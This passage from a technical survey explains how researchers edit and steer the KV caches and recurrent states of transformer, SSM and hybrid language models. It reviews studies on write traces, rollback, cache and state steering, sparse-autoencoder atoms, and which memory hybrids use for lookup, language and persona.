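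Suppose a fourth token decays the state by a factor of 0.9 and writes the value 4 under the key $(1,0)$. The decay leaves $(2.772, 5.796)$. The layer reads 2.772 for the key, adds the missing 1.228 and gets $(4, 5.796)$. Without the third token, the state would have gone from $(2, 5)$ to $(1.8, 4.5)$ and then to $(4, 4.5)$.

So only the difference, $(0, 1.296)$, remains of the third write. The decay reduced both components of the third write by a tenth. The fourth write then erased the first component, because it set the reading for $(1,0)$ to 4 regardless of its previous value. The table compares ways of removing the third item after the fourth token.

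| Amount subtracted | Resulting state | Reading for key $(1,0)$ | Reading for key $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (4, 5.796) | 4 | 5.796 |
| The original write | (2.92, 4.356) | 2.92 | 4.356 |
| 0.9 times the original write | (3.028, 4.5) | 3.028 | 4.5 |
| The remaining trace | (4, 4.5) | 4 | 4.5 |

The same reasoning works for a text of any length. Compare a run that contains the item with one that does not, and call the difference between their states the trace $T_t$. Both runs add the same new material at each later token, so the additions cancel and leave

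$$T_t = \alpha_t\,T_{t-1}\,(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$$

For each head, an editor therefore needs the original write, plus the decay, write strength and key of every later token. In Mamba-2, which has no erasing term, the trace is the original write multiplied by all the later decays. The model discards these quantities after using them. Storing every key would take memory that grows with the text, as the key half of a KV cache does. Recomputing the keys means running the text again, and an editor who can do that could leave the item out instead.

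Even the correct subtraction is exact only if later tokens would have had the same keys, values and gates without the item. In higher layers, the representations of later tokens may already contain information from it, as in a transformer.

An editor can also replace a value by writing a new one under the old key, but the result depends on when this happens. Overwriting 7 with 1 right after the third token gives $(-0.52, 1.64)$, the same state as if the value had been 1 from the start. After the fourth token, the same correction gives about $(0.38, 0.97)$, although the state should be $(4, 1.476)$. The newest value, 4, now reads as 0.38 because the old key overlaps with the new one. ROME limits this kind of damage in a weight matrix by using statistics on ordinary keys, but nothing protects the newest entries in a state from a late overwrite.

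### Going back to an earlier token

A server can simply cut a KV cache back to an earlier token. To return a recurrent state to an earlier token, an editor with a full log could try to run the recurrence backwards, subtracting each token's contribution and then reversing the decay and erasure.

This fails when a write is at full strength. In the example, the state after the fourth token is the same whatever the first component was before it, so no calculation can recover the 3.08. Weaker writes are reversible in principle, but if the token's key has length one, each step back multiplies rounding errors along that key by $1/(\alpha_t(1-\beta_t))$. With no decay and a write strength of 0.9, that factor is ten.

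In practice, the software has to save copies of the state in advance, as in the phone assistant example. Chen and colleagues also describe a problem that arises within a single answer during speculative decoding, in which a small component proposes several tokens and the full model checks them all in one pass. If the full model accepts only the first two of three tokens, it can drop the third from the KV cache, but its recurrent layers must return to the state they had after the second.

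To prepare for this, the phone's standard software kept intermediate states while it read the prompt. This took the work off the chip's fast matrix unit and added 614 milliseconds. The assistant's answers averaged only about 14 tokens, too few for the technique to make up for the delay, so each step took 2.52 seconds instead of 1.85. Chen and colleagues instead keep intermediate states only for a short stretch of recent tokens, and save longer-lived copies at the point where consecutive prompts diverge. Together with their other optimisations, this made text steps 30% faster than the standard software's fastest setting.

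### Steering through the cache

Some edits aim to change a model's general behavior, such as its tone or how much it reasons before answering. Steering usually adds a vector to the residual stream at each new token. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) instead change the KV cache once.

They ran a transformer on pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained solved examples, but only one included the reasoning. At the last token of the prompt, they took the differences between the two prompts' keys and values and averaged them over all the pairs. This gave a key vector $S^k$ and a value vector $S^v$ for each layer. To steer the model on a new question, they changed the entries of one prompt token to

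$$K^* = K + c^k S^k, \qquad V^* = V + c^v S^v$$

in every layer, where $c^k$ and $c^v$ set the strength. The model then generated its answer as usual. A change to the residual stream passes through all the layers above, so steering several layers at once can easily overshoot. Cached entries do not pass through any further layers, which makes it safer to edit all of them.

Steering made the answers longer, with the average for Llama-3.1-8B rising from 156 tokens to 297. Steering improved accuracy in 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, but adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt did better than steering in 11 of the 24. On school maths problems, steering slightly lowered the accuracy of two Llama models. The most impressive gain was on a set of harder maths problems, where steering raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the added sentence lowered it to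 62.7%.

The method could also change the form of an answer. Vectors made from step-by-step reasoning led a small model to reason step by step in 95% of its answers, but only 15% followed a less common format with labelled premises. Each figure comes from just 20 questions.

*Knowledge Packs* steers a model by editing only the values in its cache. In the two models tested, editing the middle third of the layers worked as well as editing all of them. The paper notes that no text could have produced the edited cache, so this kind of steering can do things that a prompt cannot. It also puts the model in a condition that never occurred in training.

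### Adding a vector to the state

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose had already tried a similar one-time edit on recurrent models in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024). They took the average state after examples of a behavior, subtracted the average state after examples of its opposite, and added the difference to the model's state. They tested this on a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and on RWKV-v5 with 7 billion.

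Editing the state shifted both models' answers to multiple-choice questions about behaviors such as a wish for self-preservation. Editing the state and the residual stream together usually had a slightly larger effect than either edit alone, but less than the sum of the two. Paulo and colleagues suggest that changing the residual stream already alters the state, so editing the state directly adds less.

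They also asked RWKV-v5 for a story about dogs and edited the state once, at the last token before the response. A vector computed from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English" produced a story in French. A vector for text-message style produced a chatty message about new earphones, and at twice the strength it produced only "U ok?". These individual examples show that a single edit can redirect a whole response, but not how reliably. By the formula for the trace, such an edit should fade as the model writes more, whereas an edited cache entry stays the same.

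Like Wang and Reid's edits along word directions, these vectors have a meaning the researcher chose. Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use a blunter method in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. They look for a layer that appears to restrict the flow of information and multiply activations there by 5 or 2. They report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. In the smallest Mamba, success at finding a fact in a long text rose from 84% to 92%.

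The method is supposed to target a small set of components, but in that Mamba model it selected 668 of 768. Turning up that many is hard to distinguish from turning up the whole layer. The method may help a model use its memory better, but it can't be used to change what the model stores about a single item in the prompt.

### Replacing one write with another

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, tries to edit individual writes. Young trained a sparse autoencoder on the recurrent states of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of patterns, called atoms, and reconstructs a model's activations from a few of them at a time. Here each atom is a column times a row, $v\,w^\top$, the same form as a single write $v_t k_t^\top$. The atoms take only this shape from the updates and were learned from accumulated states, although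 Young calls them a dictionary of updates.

To test the atoms, Young replaced the model's own write at one token in one head with the atom that was most active there, then let the model continue. The KL divergence measures how much this changed the model's predictions, with 0 meaning no change. For comparison, Young also replaced the write with a random atom and, separately, deleted it. The table gives the median KL divergence for one head in each of three layers.

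| Layer | Learned atom | Write deleted | Random atom | Learned atom better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The learned atom did better than deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions, but deletion is a weak baseline. In layers 1 and 17, the atom still caused about 70% as much change as deleting the write. In a wider test in layer 9, the model's top next-token prediction changed in about 40% of cases with the atom, compared with 63% to 70% after deletion.

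The absolute sizes of these effects are doubtful. In the same layer 9 head, deleting every write where one of the two classes of atoms was active raised the model's prediction error by only 0.005 bits per token, which is hard to reconcile with such large changes from a single write. The atom's advantage over deletion is more credible, because it also appeared in every other layer 9 head that Young could test.

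The special shape of the atoms made no difference in this model, since an ordinary dictionary did equally well once Young reduced its output to the single strongest column-times-row pattern. Less than 1% of the atoms reappeared when Young retrained the dictionary from another random starting point, so an editor cannot expect each concept to have a fixed atom.

The test also worked in a small Mamba-2, where the atom beat deletion at 88.1% of 2,500 positions. It failed in three other models:

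- In Qwen3.5-4B, the atom beat deletion at 48% of positions, no better than chance, although the dictionary reconstructed the states more accurately than in the smaller model.
- In a DeltaNet without decay, the figure was 48.3%, even though the best atoms pointed in almost the same direction as the model's own writes.
- In RWKV-7, it was 45.3%.

Young's explanation for the DeltaNet result is that accumulated history dominates a state without decay, so the atoms learn the average direction of past writes and miss what is specific to the latest write.

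### Predicting the effect of an edit

Young also derives a formula for how much adding an atom to the state at token $t_0$ changes a word's score at a later token $t$:

$$\Delta \ell \approx G\,(w\cdot q_t)\,(v\cdot u)$$

Here $q_t$ is the later token's query, and $u$ is the word's vector in the model's output matrix. The factor $G$, the product of the decays in between, is how much of the atom survives. The other two factors measure how well the query matches the atom's key side and how strongly the atom's value side favors the word.

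The product of decays leaves out the delta rule's erasing term. For the third write in the example, it predicts a remaining trace of $(0.972, 1.296)$, but the true trace is $(0, 1.296)$. The approximation is good only when later keys hardly overlap with the atom's key. It also replaces everything the later layers do with a single scaling factor.

Young reports a median $R^2$ of 0.98 between predicted and measured changes, where 1 would be a perfect fit. According to the main text, the formula has no fitted parameters, but in the appendix Young fits $G$ to the measurements, separately for each combination of prompt, atom and word. In another test, Young used the formula to choose a direction for a given word and wrote it to the state at one position. The word's score moved in the predicted direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the predicted and measured sizes of the change had a correlation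 of only 0.16. So the formula is useful for choosing the direction of an edit in this model, but much less useful for choosing its size.

To test the effect on generated text, Young wrote the chosen direction at three consecutive positions, at three times the usual strength. Among words the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share that appeared in the next 20 tokens rose from 33.3% to 100%. The 300 trials came from 30 prompts, so they are not independent. Words initially ranked below about 10,000th never appeared. Doubling the strength of the edit made it less effective overall.

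Paulo and colleagues steered Mamba through its stored state two years before *WriteSAE*. Young cites their paper among work on the vectors that layers produce, and presents the *WriteSAE* result as, to the author's knowledge, the first reported case of steering an SSM or hybrid through its stored state. The new parts of *WriteSAE* are its edits shaped like single writes and the formula for choosing them.

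The formula did not work for Mamba-2 or for the tested head of Qwen3.5-4B, where its $R^2$ was slightly below zero. In Mamba-2, 3,600 attempts to make a chosen word appear had no effect. A broader edit did work in another layer of Qwen3.5-4B, where Young strengthened the atoms most active at the ends of sentences. Line breaks fell from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, while strengthening a random atom raised them to 19.0. The fall is the opposite of what one might expect from strengthening sentence-end atoms, so being able to steer with these atoms does not mean that anyone knows what they represent.

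## Hybrid models: what each memory does when both are present

A performance gap between a transformer and an SSM may come from differences in tuning or proportions as well as memory. Hybrids avoid this problem because their KV cache and recurrent state come from one training run and store information about the same prompt. A researcher can remove or change one memory and leave the rest of the model alone. But the two memories learned to work together, so a test on a hybrid shows how that model divides work between them, which may differ from what either could do alone.

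### Switching off attention

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) tested three hybrids: two sizes of RecurrentGemma, whose attention reaches back only 2,048 tokens, and Jamba-Mini-1.6, whose attention covers the whole text. They hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco among essays of up to 4,096 tokens and asked the models for it. In each attention layer, they kept only the heads with the most sharply focused attention and set the others' output to zero.

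With no heads left, all three models scored 0%. Repeating the text and the question, a trick designed to help SSMs retrieve, did not help. Jamba, however, still found the sentence nearly every time with 5 of the 32 heads in each attention layer, or about 15%. (The paper is inconsistent about where Jamba's accuracy collapses, giving six heads in one place and four in another.)

With the same five heads, Jamba stayed within six points of its normal score on MMLU, but with no heads it lost about 42 points, as would be expected if choosing an answer letter requires a lookup. On GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks, it lost less than ten points in both cases, though most GLUE tasks have only two or three possible answers, which limits how far a score can fall.

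In the smaller RecurrentGemma, Michalak and Abreu also hid individual tokens from attention. The unmodified model scored 50.3%. Hiding the target sentence while the model wrote its answer lowered the score to 3.7%, and hiding everything except the target sentence raised it to 85.7%. Switching attention off only while the model read the prompt did not hurt the score, which was 68.8%. The keys and values cached in that run were computed with attention off, but they still contained enough information for the lookup. So attention has to be available when the model answers, but other layers can prepare the information it retrieves.

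Removing layers can't support Michalak and Abreu's conclusion that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval, because a model may fail without a component for many reasons. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) separately removed each kind of layer from Qwen3.5-0.8B. The model's MMLU score fell from 48.9% to 25.0% without its 18 recurrent layers, and to 21.4% without its 6 attention layers. Its score on school maths problems fell from 35% to zero in both cases. Results like these show that the model needs both kinds of layer, but they don't show what each kind does.

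### Ten heads out of 512

If retrieval depends on a few attention heads, a hybrid should work well with only those. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) tested this, building on their earlier work on Gather-and-Aggregate heads. They switched off each of the 512 attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B in turn and ranked them by how much worse the model became at dictionary lookup. They kept the top few, replaced the rest with recurrent heads similar to Mamba-2's, and trained the resulting hybrid to imitate the original model.

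The table shows the scores in per cent. The last two columns give the average scores on retrieval-heavy tests and on knowledge tests, each as a share of the original model's average.

| Attention heads kept | Dictionary lookup | Details from web pages | Retrieval-heavy tests | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 49.2 | 101.4 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 66.0 | 88.3 | 100.1 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 101.3 |
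| 20 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 95.8 | 101.9 |
| 512 (original) | 99.3 | 78.6 | 100 | 100 |

Five attention heads close most of the retrieval gap, while knowledge scores barely change in any row. A converted Qwen2.5-1.5B showed the same pattern.

In the version with 20 attention heads, Bick and colleagues then switched off the remaining heads one at a time. Removing any one of 11 attention heads brought dictionary lookup accuracy below 70%, but only 5 of the 492 recurrent heads had this effect. This is partly because the 20 attention heads were chosen as the original model's best retrievers. Removing one of those 5 recurrent heads, in layer 9, reduced accuracy to 1.6%, and only three attention heads lowered accuracy further when removed. The paper does not explain what this recurrent head does. It may store some of the pairs, but it could also prepare something that the attention heads in layers 10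 and 11 depend on.

With the 20 attention heads in place, the recurrent state could be much smaller. Cutting its dimension from 64 to 8 left the knowledge scores unchanged and lowered the retrieval-heavy average from 95.8% to 90.0% of the original model's. At a dimension of 4, the average fell to 81.0% and dictionary lookup to 72.6%. The state therefore still contributed to retrieval, though far less than in a model without attention.

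Bick and colleagues calculate that their hybrid needs 11 MB of memory at 4,096 tokens, compared with 134 MB for the original and 36 MB for a hybrid that keeps a quarter of the attention layers. The 11 MB figure is for a hybrid with ten attention heads and a state dimension of 8, but they tested the small state's accuracy with 20 heads.

### One memory of the context at a time

Removing a layer removes both its memory of the context and its processing of the question. Afendulev and colleagues separate these effects with a method called split-prefill. The model reads a context, and they save its KV cache and its recurrent state, including the last few inputs to the short convolutions. The model then reads the question with both memories, only the cache, or only the state. All layers still process the question, so dropping one memory removes only what that kind of layer stored from the context.

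Two of the four tasks required an exact lookup. One was to find the value for a key in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries, and the other was to find the item at a given position in a list. In the third task, the context included an instruction to answer only in a certain language, and the question was in English. In the fourth, the context described a persona, such as a pirate, and a separate language model judged whether the answer fit the persona. The scores are percentages.

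| Task | Qwen3.5-4B, both | Cache only | State only | Falcon-H1-3B, both | Cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 100 | 89 | 0 | 100 | 64 | 0 |
| List position | 100 | 98 | 0 | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| Output language | 97 | 1 | 70 | 94 | 1 | 79 |
| Persona | 69 | 14 | 49 | 71 | 6 | 28 |

Exact lookup worked only with the cache. Without it, the models scored zero even when the dictionaries and lists were very short, so the state's limited capacity cannot explain the failures. The other two tasks depended on the state instead. With only the cache, the models almost never answered in the requested language, even though the cache contained the instruction.

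When asked which language to use, Qwen3.5-9B with only its cache gave the correct language's name in English 90% of the time and in the requested language only 5% of the time. With only its recurrent state, it gave the name in the requested language 95% of the time, such as "Français" rather than "French". The test had just 20 languages, and Falcon-H1-3B did not show the pattern.

The split between the memories is also less sharp in larger Falcon models. Falcon-H1-34B followed the language instruction in 41% of cases with only the state and 25% with only the cache. For personas, it scored 18% with only the state and 33% with only the cache. Lookup still depended almost entirely on the cache, and every model tested scored at most 2% with only the state.

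Afendulev and colleagues describe a software problem that can affect anyone repeating these tests. Much of the public code for hybrids uses a restored recurrent state only when it processes one token at a time. If the question arrives as a block, the code ignores the state and starts from zero without reporting an error. The researcher then measures a model that has no context and may conclude that the state is empty. In one of their models, restoring the state changed the output scores by exactly 0 when they fed in the question as a block, and by as much as 12.1 when they fed it in token by token.

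### Facts from one context, language from another

Split-prefill leaves one memory full and the other blank, a condition that never occurred in training, and Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that this may cause some of the failures. Their second method, state-swap, fills both memories from real contexts. They used two contexts, each with its own dictionary and language instruction, so the same key had a different value in each. They combined the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from the other, then asked the model for the value of a key.

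The models answered with the value from the cache's context, in the language of the state's context. The value and language both fit this pattern in all cases for Qwen3.5-4B and in 99% for Falcon-H1-3B. In the larger models, the value also always came from the cache's context, but the language matched the state's context less reliably, so both fit the pattern in 87% to 89% of cases for Falcon-H1-7B and about 72% for Falcon-H1-34B.

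This makes it unlikely that the first results were just a side effect of blank memories. The mixture is still unnatural, because no ordinary prompt produces a cache and a state that describe different texts. Even so, it shows which memory the model follows when the two disagree, though it can't show that the other memory lacks the information. Afendulev and colleagues limit their claims to how each memory affects the answer.

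### Words that were never on the list

Afendulev and colleagues borrowed two tests of false memory from psychology to find out what the state keeps if it can't return exact items. In the first, the model reads a list of related words, such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", and has to say whether the list included "sleep", which it did not. With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly answered yes for 87% of these missing related words, compared with 10% of unrelated words. With only the cache, it never made this mistake. Falcon-H1-3B made it in 45% of cases with only the state and 5% with only the cache.

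A state that adds up overlapping vectors, as in the three-key example, would behave like this. If the vectors stored for "bed", "pillow" and "dream" all point in nearly the same direction as the one for "sleep", a query for "sleep" may match the state as strongly as a query for a word that was on the list.

The second test asked about words whose parts had occurred in different list items, such as "sunlight" when the list contained "sunflower" and "moonlight". With only its state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of these words, compared with 18% when only the first part had occurred and 5% when only the second had. Afendulev and colleagues infer that the state keeps features of the words but loses how those features belong together. This evidence is weaker because the same model recognised only 53% of the words that were on the list. With only its state, Qwen3.5-27B accepted words about equally often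 whether one or both parts had occurred.

### Recurrent layers build the query

In the cache-only test, recurrent layers still processed the question. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) examined what these layers contribute at that stage. Each prompt contained a dictionary of eight pairs (such as "mango=wood"), a question about one key, and the start of the answer, "The value of mango is", so the correct next token was the value.

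Qwen3.5-9B has eight blocks of three Gated DeltaNet layers, with an attention layer after each block. When Zeng and colleagues cut the model off after different layers, its lookup accuracy stayed at chance until the remaining layers included attention layer 19. They call this layer the reader and identify two recurrent blocks below it that the lookup relies on.

The first block, called Encode, is the model's bottom three layers. Silencing them lowered accuracy from 100% to 1%, but replacing the whole block with a single linear map, applied to each token separately, restored it to 100%. So for this task the block only has to pass on each token's identity, which involves no memory. Silencing it also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to over 1,000, so almost any task would fail without it.

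The Address block, layers 16 to 18, has a more specific effect. Zeng and colleagues took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the block's output at the last token from the first prompt to the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the prompts' format. Copying any other single block's output never had this effect.

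The Address block mainly changes the reader's query rather than the stored keys. Zeng and colleagues tested this by recomputing the reader's attention with either the query or the keys taken from a run without the block. The reader still gave the most attention to the right entry in every prompt when the keys came from that run, but in only about half of the prompts when the query did.

The information reaches the last token through the recurrent state. Zeng and colleagues ran both prompts up to the token before the last and copied only the states of the three Address layers. This redirected the answer in 99% of cases. Replacing the Address block's input at the last token while leaving the states alone never redirected it. Copying the states of the first block or of the block just before Address also had no effect.

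In these prompts, the start of the answer repeats the key, so "mango" is only a few tokens from the end. The state has to carry one word across those few tokens, which is much easier than storing a dictionary. Experiments on pure SSMs showed that a state can hold a name across a whole sentence, but these transplants do not test how long a hybrid's state can keep the target of a search.

### A borrowed block

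Granite 4.0, a hybrid family from IBM, uses Mamba-2 where Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet. Zeng and colleagues replaced the Address block in a model from one family with the Address block from a model in the other. The two models represent tokens differently, so the researchers fitted linear maps to translate between them, leaving both models' weights unchanged. For comparison, they tried a linear map in place of the block. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

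| Block taken from | Inserted into | Block removed | Linear map only | Borrowed block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite4.0-1B | 1 | 24 | 92 |
| Granite4.0-1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30 | 28 | 95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite4.0-7B | 0 | 14 | 94 |
| Granite4.0-7B | Qwen3.5-9B, cut off after layer 19 | 35 | 30 | 46 |

The linear maps' low scores rule out translation alone as the explanation. A borrowed block with its recurrent layers silenced did no better, scoring at most 28%. The last row is a partial failure, since the receiving model scored 75% with its own block. Granite4.0-7B splits the job between two blocks separated by an attention layer, and Zeng and colleagues had to insert the blocks without that layer.

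Two recurrent designs with different state-update rules can thus serve the same function in this task. This supports the idea that hybrids in general use recurrent layers to prepare queries, though the evidence covers only two families and one kind of lookup.

### More blocks in larger models

Zeng and colleagues compared six Qwen3.5 models, averaging over three prompt formats, and found that removing the Address block often had a much smaller effect than transplanting its output. Without the block, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy stayed at 100% in the main prompt format, although the reader's attention to the right entry dropped from 83% to 6%. Later attention layers found the answer instead.

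| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy without them (%) | Answers redirected by transplant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 6 | 99 |
| 2B | 1 | 41 | 100 |
| 4B | 1 | 94 | 70 |
| 9B | 1 | 92 | 98 |
| 27B | 5 | 100 | 98 |
| 35B-A3B | 3 | 34 | 75 |

In the four smaller models, one block sets the target for the first reader, and later readers use the same target. In the two largest, several blocks each set the target for the readers after them, and no single transplant changes the answer. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, which passes the target from one reader to the next in the smaller models but not in the larger ones.

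The five blocks in the 27B model determine what the model looks up whenever they are present, though a researcher who relied on removal would have called them irrelevant to retrieval. In the 4B and 9B models, Zeng and colleagues found that the blocks after Address carry a weaker signal of the target, which later readers can use if the stronger signal is missing. The 35B-A3B model, which uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, lost most of its accuracy, so size alone does not produce such a backup.

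### A key that the question doesn't mention

Both prompts in Zeng and colleagues' transplants had the same dictionary, so copying the answer would have had the same effect as copying the target of the search. The shift in the reader's attention is evidence against the answer having been copied, but giving the two prompts different facts is a better test. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) ran this test with questions that require two lookups.

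To test what the residual vector at the last token encodes, Kale and colleagues copied it from one story into another. In the first story, the ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the office, and the question is where the ball is. In the second, Alice is in the garden, and the line that gave her location in the first story now places Bob in the kitchen. After the copy, the model should output "office" if the vector encodes the finished answer, "garden" if it encodes Alice as the key for the next lookup, and "kitchen" if it encodes only a line number.

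In two hybrids, Nemotron-H and Granite-H, the vector acted mostly as a key up to the input of the last attention layer, and as a finished answer after that layer. When Kale and colleagues moved Alice to a different place in the second story, her new place ranked first among seven candidates in 86% of cases in Nemotron-H and 71% in Granite-H, against 14% by chance. In a harder version that separated the key from its line number, the figures fell to 39% and 35%, so the vector also carries some information about position.

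Recurrent layers help carry the key to this point. Kale and colleagues made two runs that differed only in the key, Alice or Bob, and swapped the outputs of selected recurrent layers from one run to the other. In all four hybrids they tested, this weakened the lookup for Alice and partly replaced it with a lookup for Bob. Swapping the outputs of other recurrent layers also produced some lookup for Bob but left the lookup for Alice nearly intact, so the selected layers matter most for keeping the original key.

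So far this agrees with Zeng and colleagues, but Kale and colleagues also found retrieval from recurrent memory. In some hybrids, writing a different fact into the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer raised the odds of the model answering with that fact by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. At the upper end, this would turn a probability of 10% into 23%. These hybrids found the fact by its key, not its position. Three of the seven hybrids tested showed no such effect, and neither architecture nor training explains which ones do.

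This contradicts the claim that recurrent layers in hybrids never retrieve anything, but the effect is modest. It is also compatible with the zeros in the state-only tests, because the odds can shift toward the right answer without making it the most likely one. Qwen3.5 also ends with an attention layer, so it has no recurrent layers where Kale and colleagues found the effect.

### Training changes the balance

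The short dictionaries and stories in these tests are unlike most documents. In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) used question-answering tasks with an average context of 84,000 tokens. Like Afendulev and colleagues, they let only one memory carry information from the context to the question. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to try to change how it uses its memories.

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to answer correctly with both memories available. Lee and colleagues added an auxiliary loss for answers given while attention could not reach the context, so that the model had to rely on its state. As a control, they also cut off the state and left attention available. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

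| Training | Both memories | Cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 30.2 | 20.2 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| With added practice on the state | 38.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| With added practice on the cache | 35.6 | 28.0 | 11.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved the use of the cache but not the use of the state. Training on the state more than quadrupled the state-only score and also gave the best result with both memories. The gain averaged 8.0 points on tasks with long contexts, compared with 0.2 points on tasks with short ones. Lee and colleagues halved the number of training steps to offset the extra computation, so the improvement does not come from using more computation in training.

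Some of the rise in the state-only score must have another cause, because practice on the cache also doubled it. The model may have learned to cope with either memory missing. The state-only scores also don't show whether the model had learned exact lookup from its state, since some answers may come from general knowledge, guessing or the gist of the document.

The loss of accuracy also depended on the type of question. Before fine-tuning, the model with only its cache kept 63% of its normal accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the context, and 46% when it did not. It kept 60% on questions that depend on one piece of evidence and 50% on those that need several. Lee and colleagues conclude that recurrent layers are better at combining information from different places. That is plausible, but the language and persona tests showed that the state also affects how a model answers,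 so a model that loses its state may do worse even if it has found all the evidence.

### Fitting the results together

The studies appear to disagree because they interfere with a lookup at different moments. Suppose a prompt begins with an instruction to answer in French, then lists locker numbers, including 4417 for Nadia, and ends with a question about Nadia's locker. The model has to keep 4417 available, carry the name "Nadia" from the question to the start of the answer, and retain the instruction to answer in French. A hybrid can use different memories for these tasks.

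In split-prefill, Afendulev and colleagues clear the recurrent state between the list and the question. The instruction to use French loses its effect, but the lookup still works because the number is in the cache and the recurrent layers can pick up "Nadia" from the question. Zeng and colleagues intervene after the model has processed the question, when the state already contains the name. Replacing the state at that point makes attention look up someone else's locker. Michalak and Abreu switch off the attention that performs the lookup, so the model can't use the name to retrieve the cached number.

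In the hybrids tested, the cache mostly holds the stored item, while the recurrent state helps carry information about which item to look up and strongly affects how the model answers. The cache is therefore the place to start when editing Nadia's number, but the state is the better place to change whose number the model looks up or what language it replies in.

This account may apply only to prompts where the question comes after the text it refers to, as in these lookup tests. In that order, the model has to keep the target only over a short stretch of text. If the question came first, the model would have to keep the target through a long document, and it is unclear which memory would do so.

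### Why a pure SSM may work differently

A hybrid's recurrent layers are trained together with its attention layers. If attention already retrieves the right locker number, also storing it in the state barely improves the model's predictions, so the recurrent layers get little training signal to store it. Lee and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the state became more useful after some training without attention to the context.

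A pure SSM's only memory is its state, and the phone book and associative recall tests showed that this state does hold individual items. Even the converted Llama with no attention heads retrieved 13.2% of dictionary values, while the hybrids in the split-prefill tests retrieved practically none from their states. The finding that hybrids can make do with a small state also doesn't apply to pure SSMs, where a larger state usually improves recall.

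The same caution applies to attention. The cache-only hybrids failed to follow a language instruction, but ordinary transformers, whose only memory is a KV cache, routinely follow such instructions. A cache can therefore control the language of an answer, but in these hybrids it mostly doesn't, presumably because the recurrent layers learned to control it instead during training.
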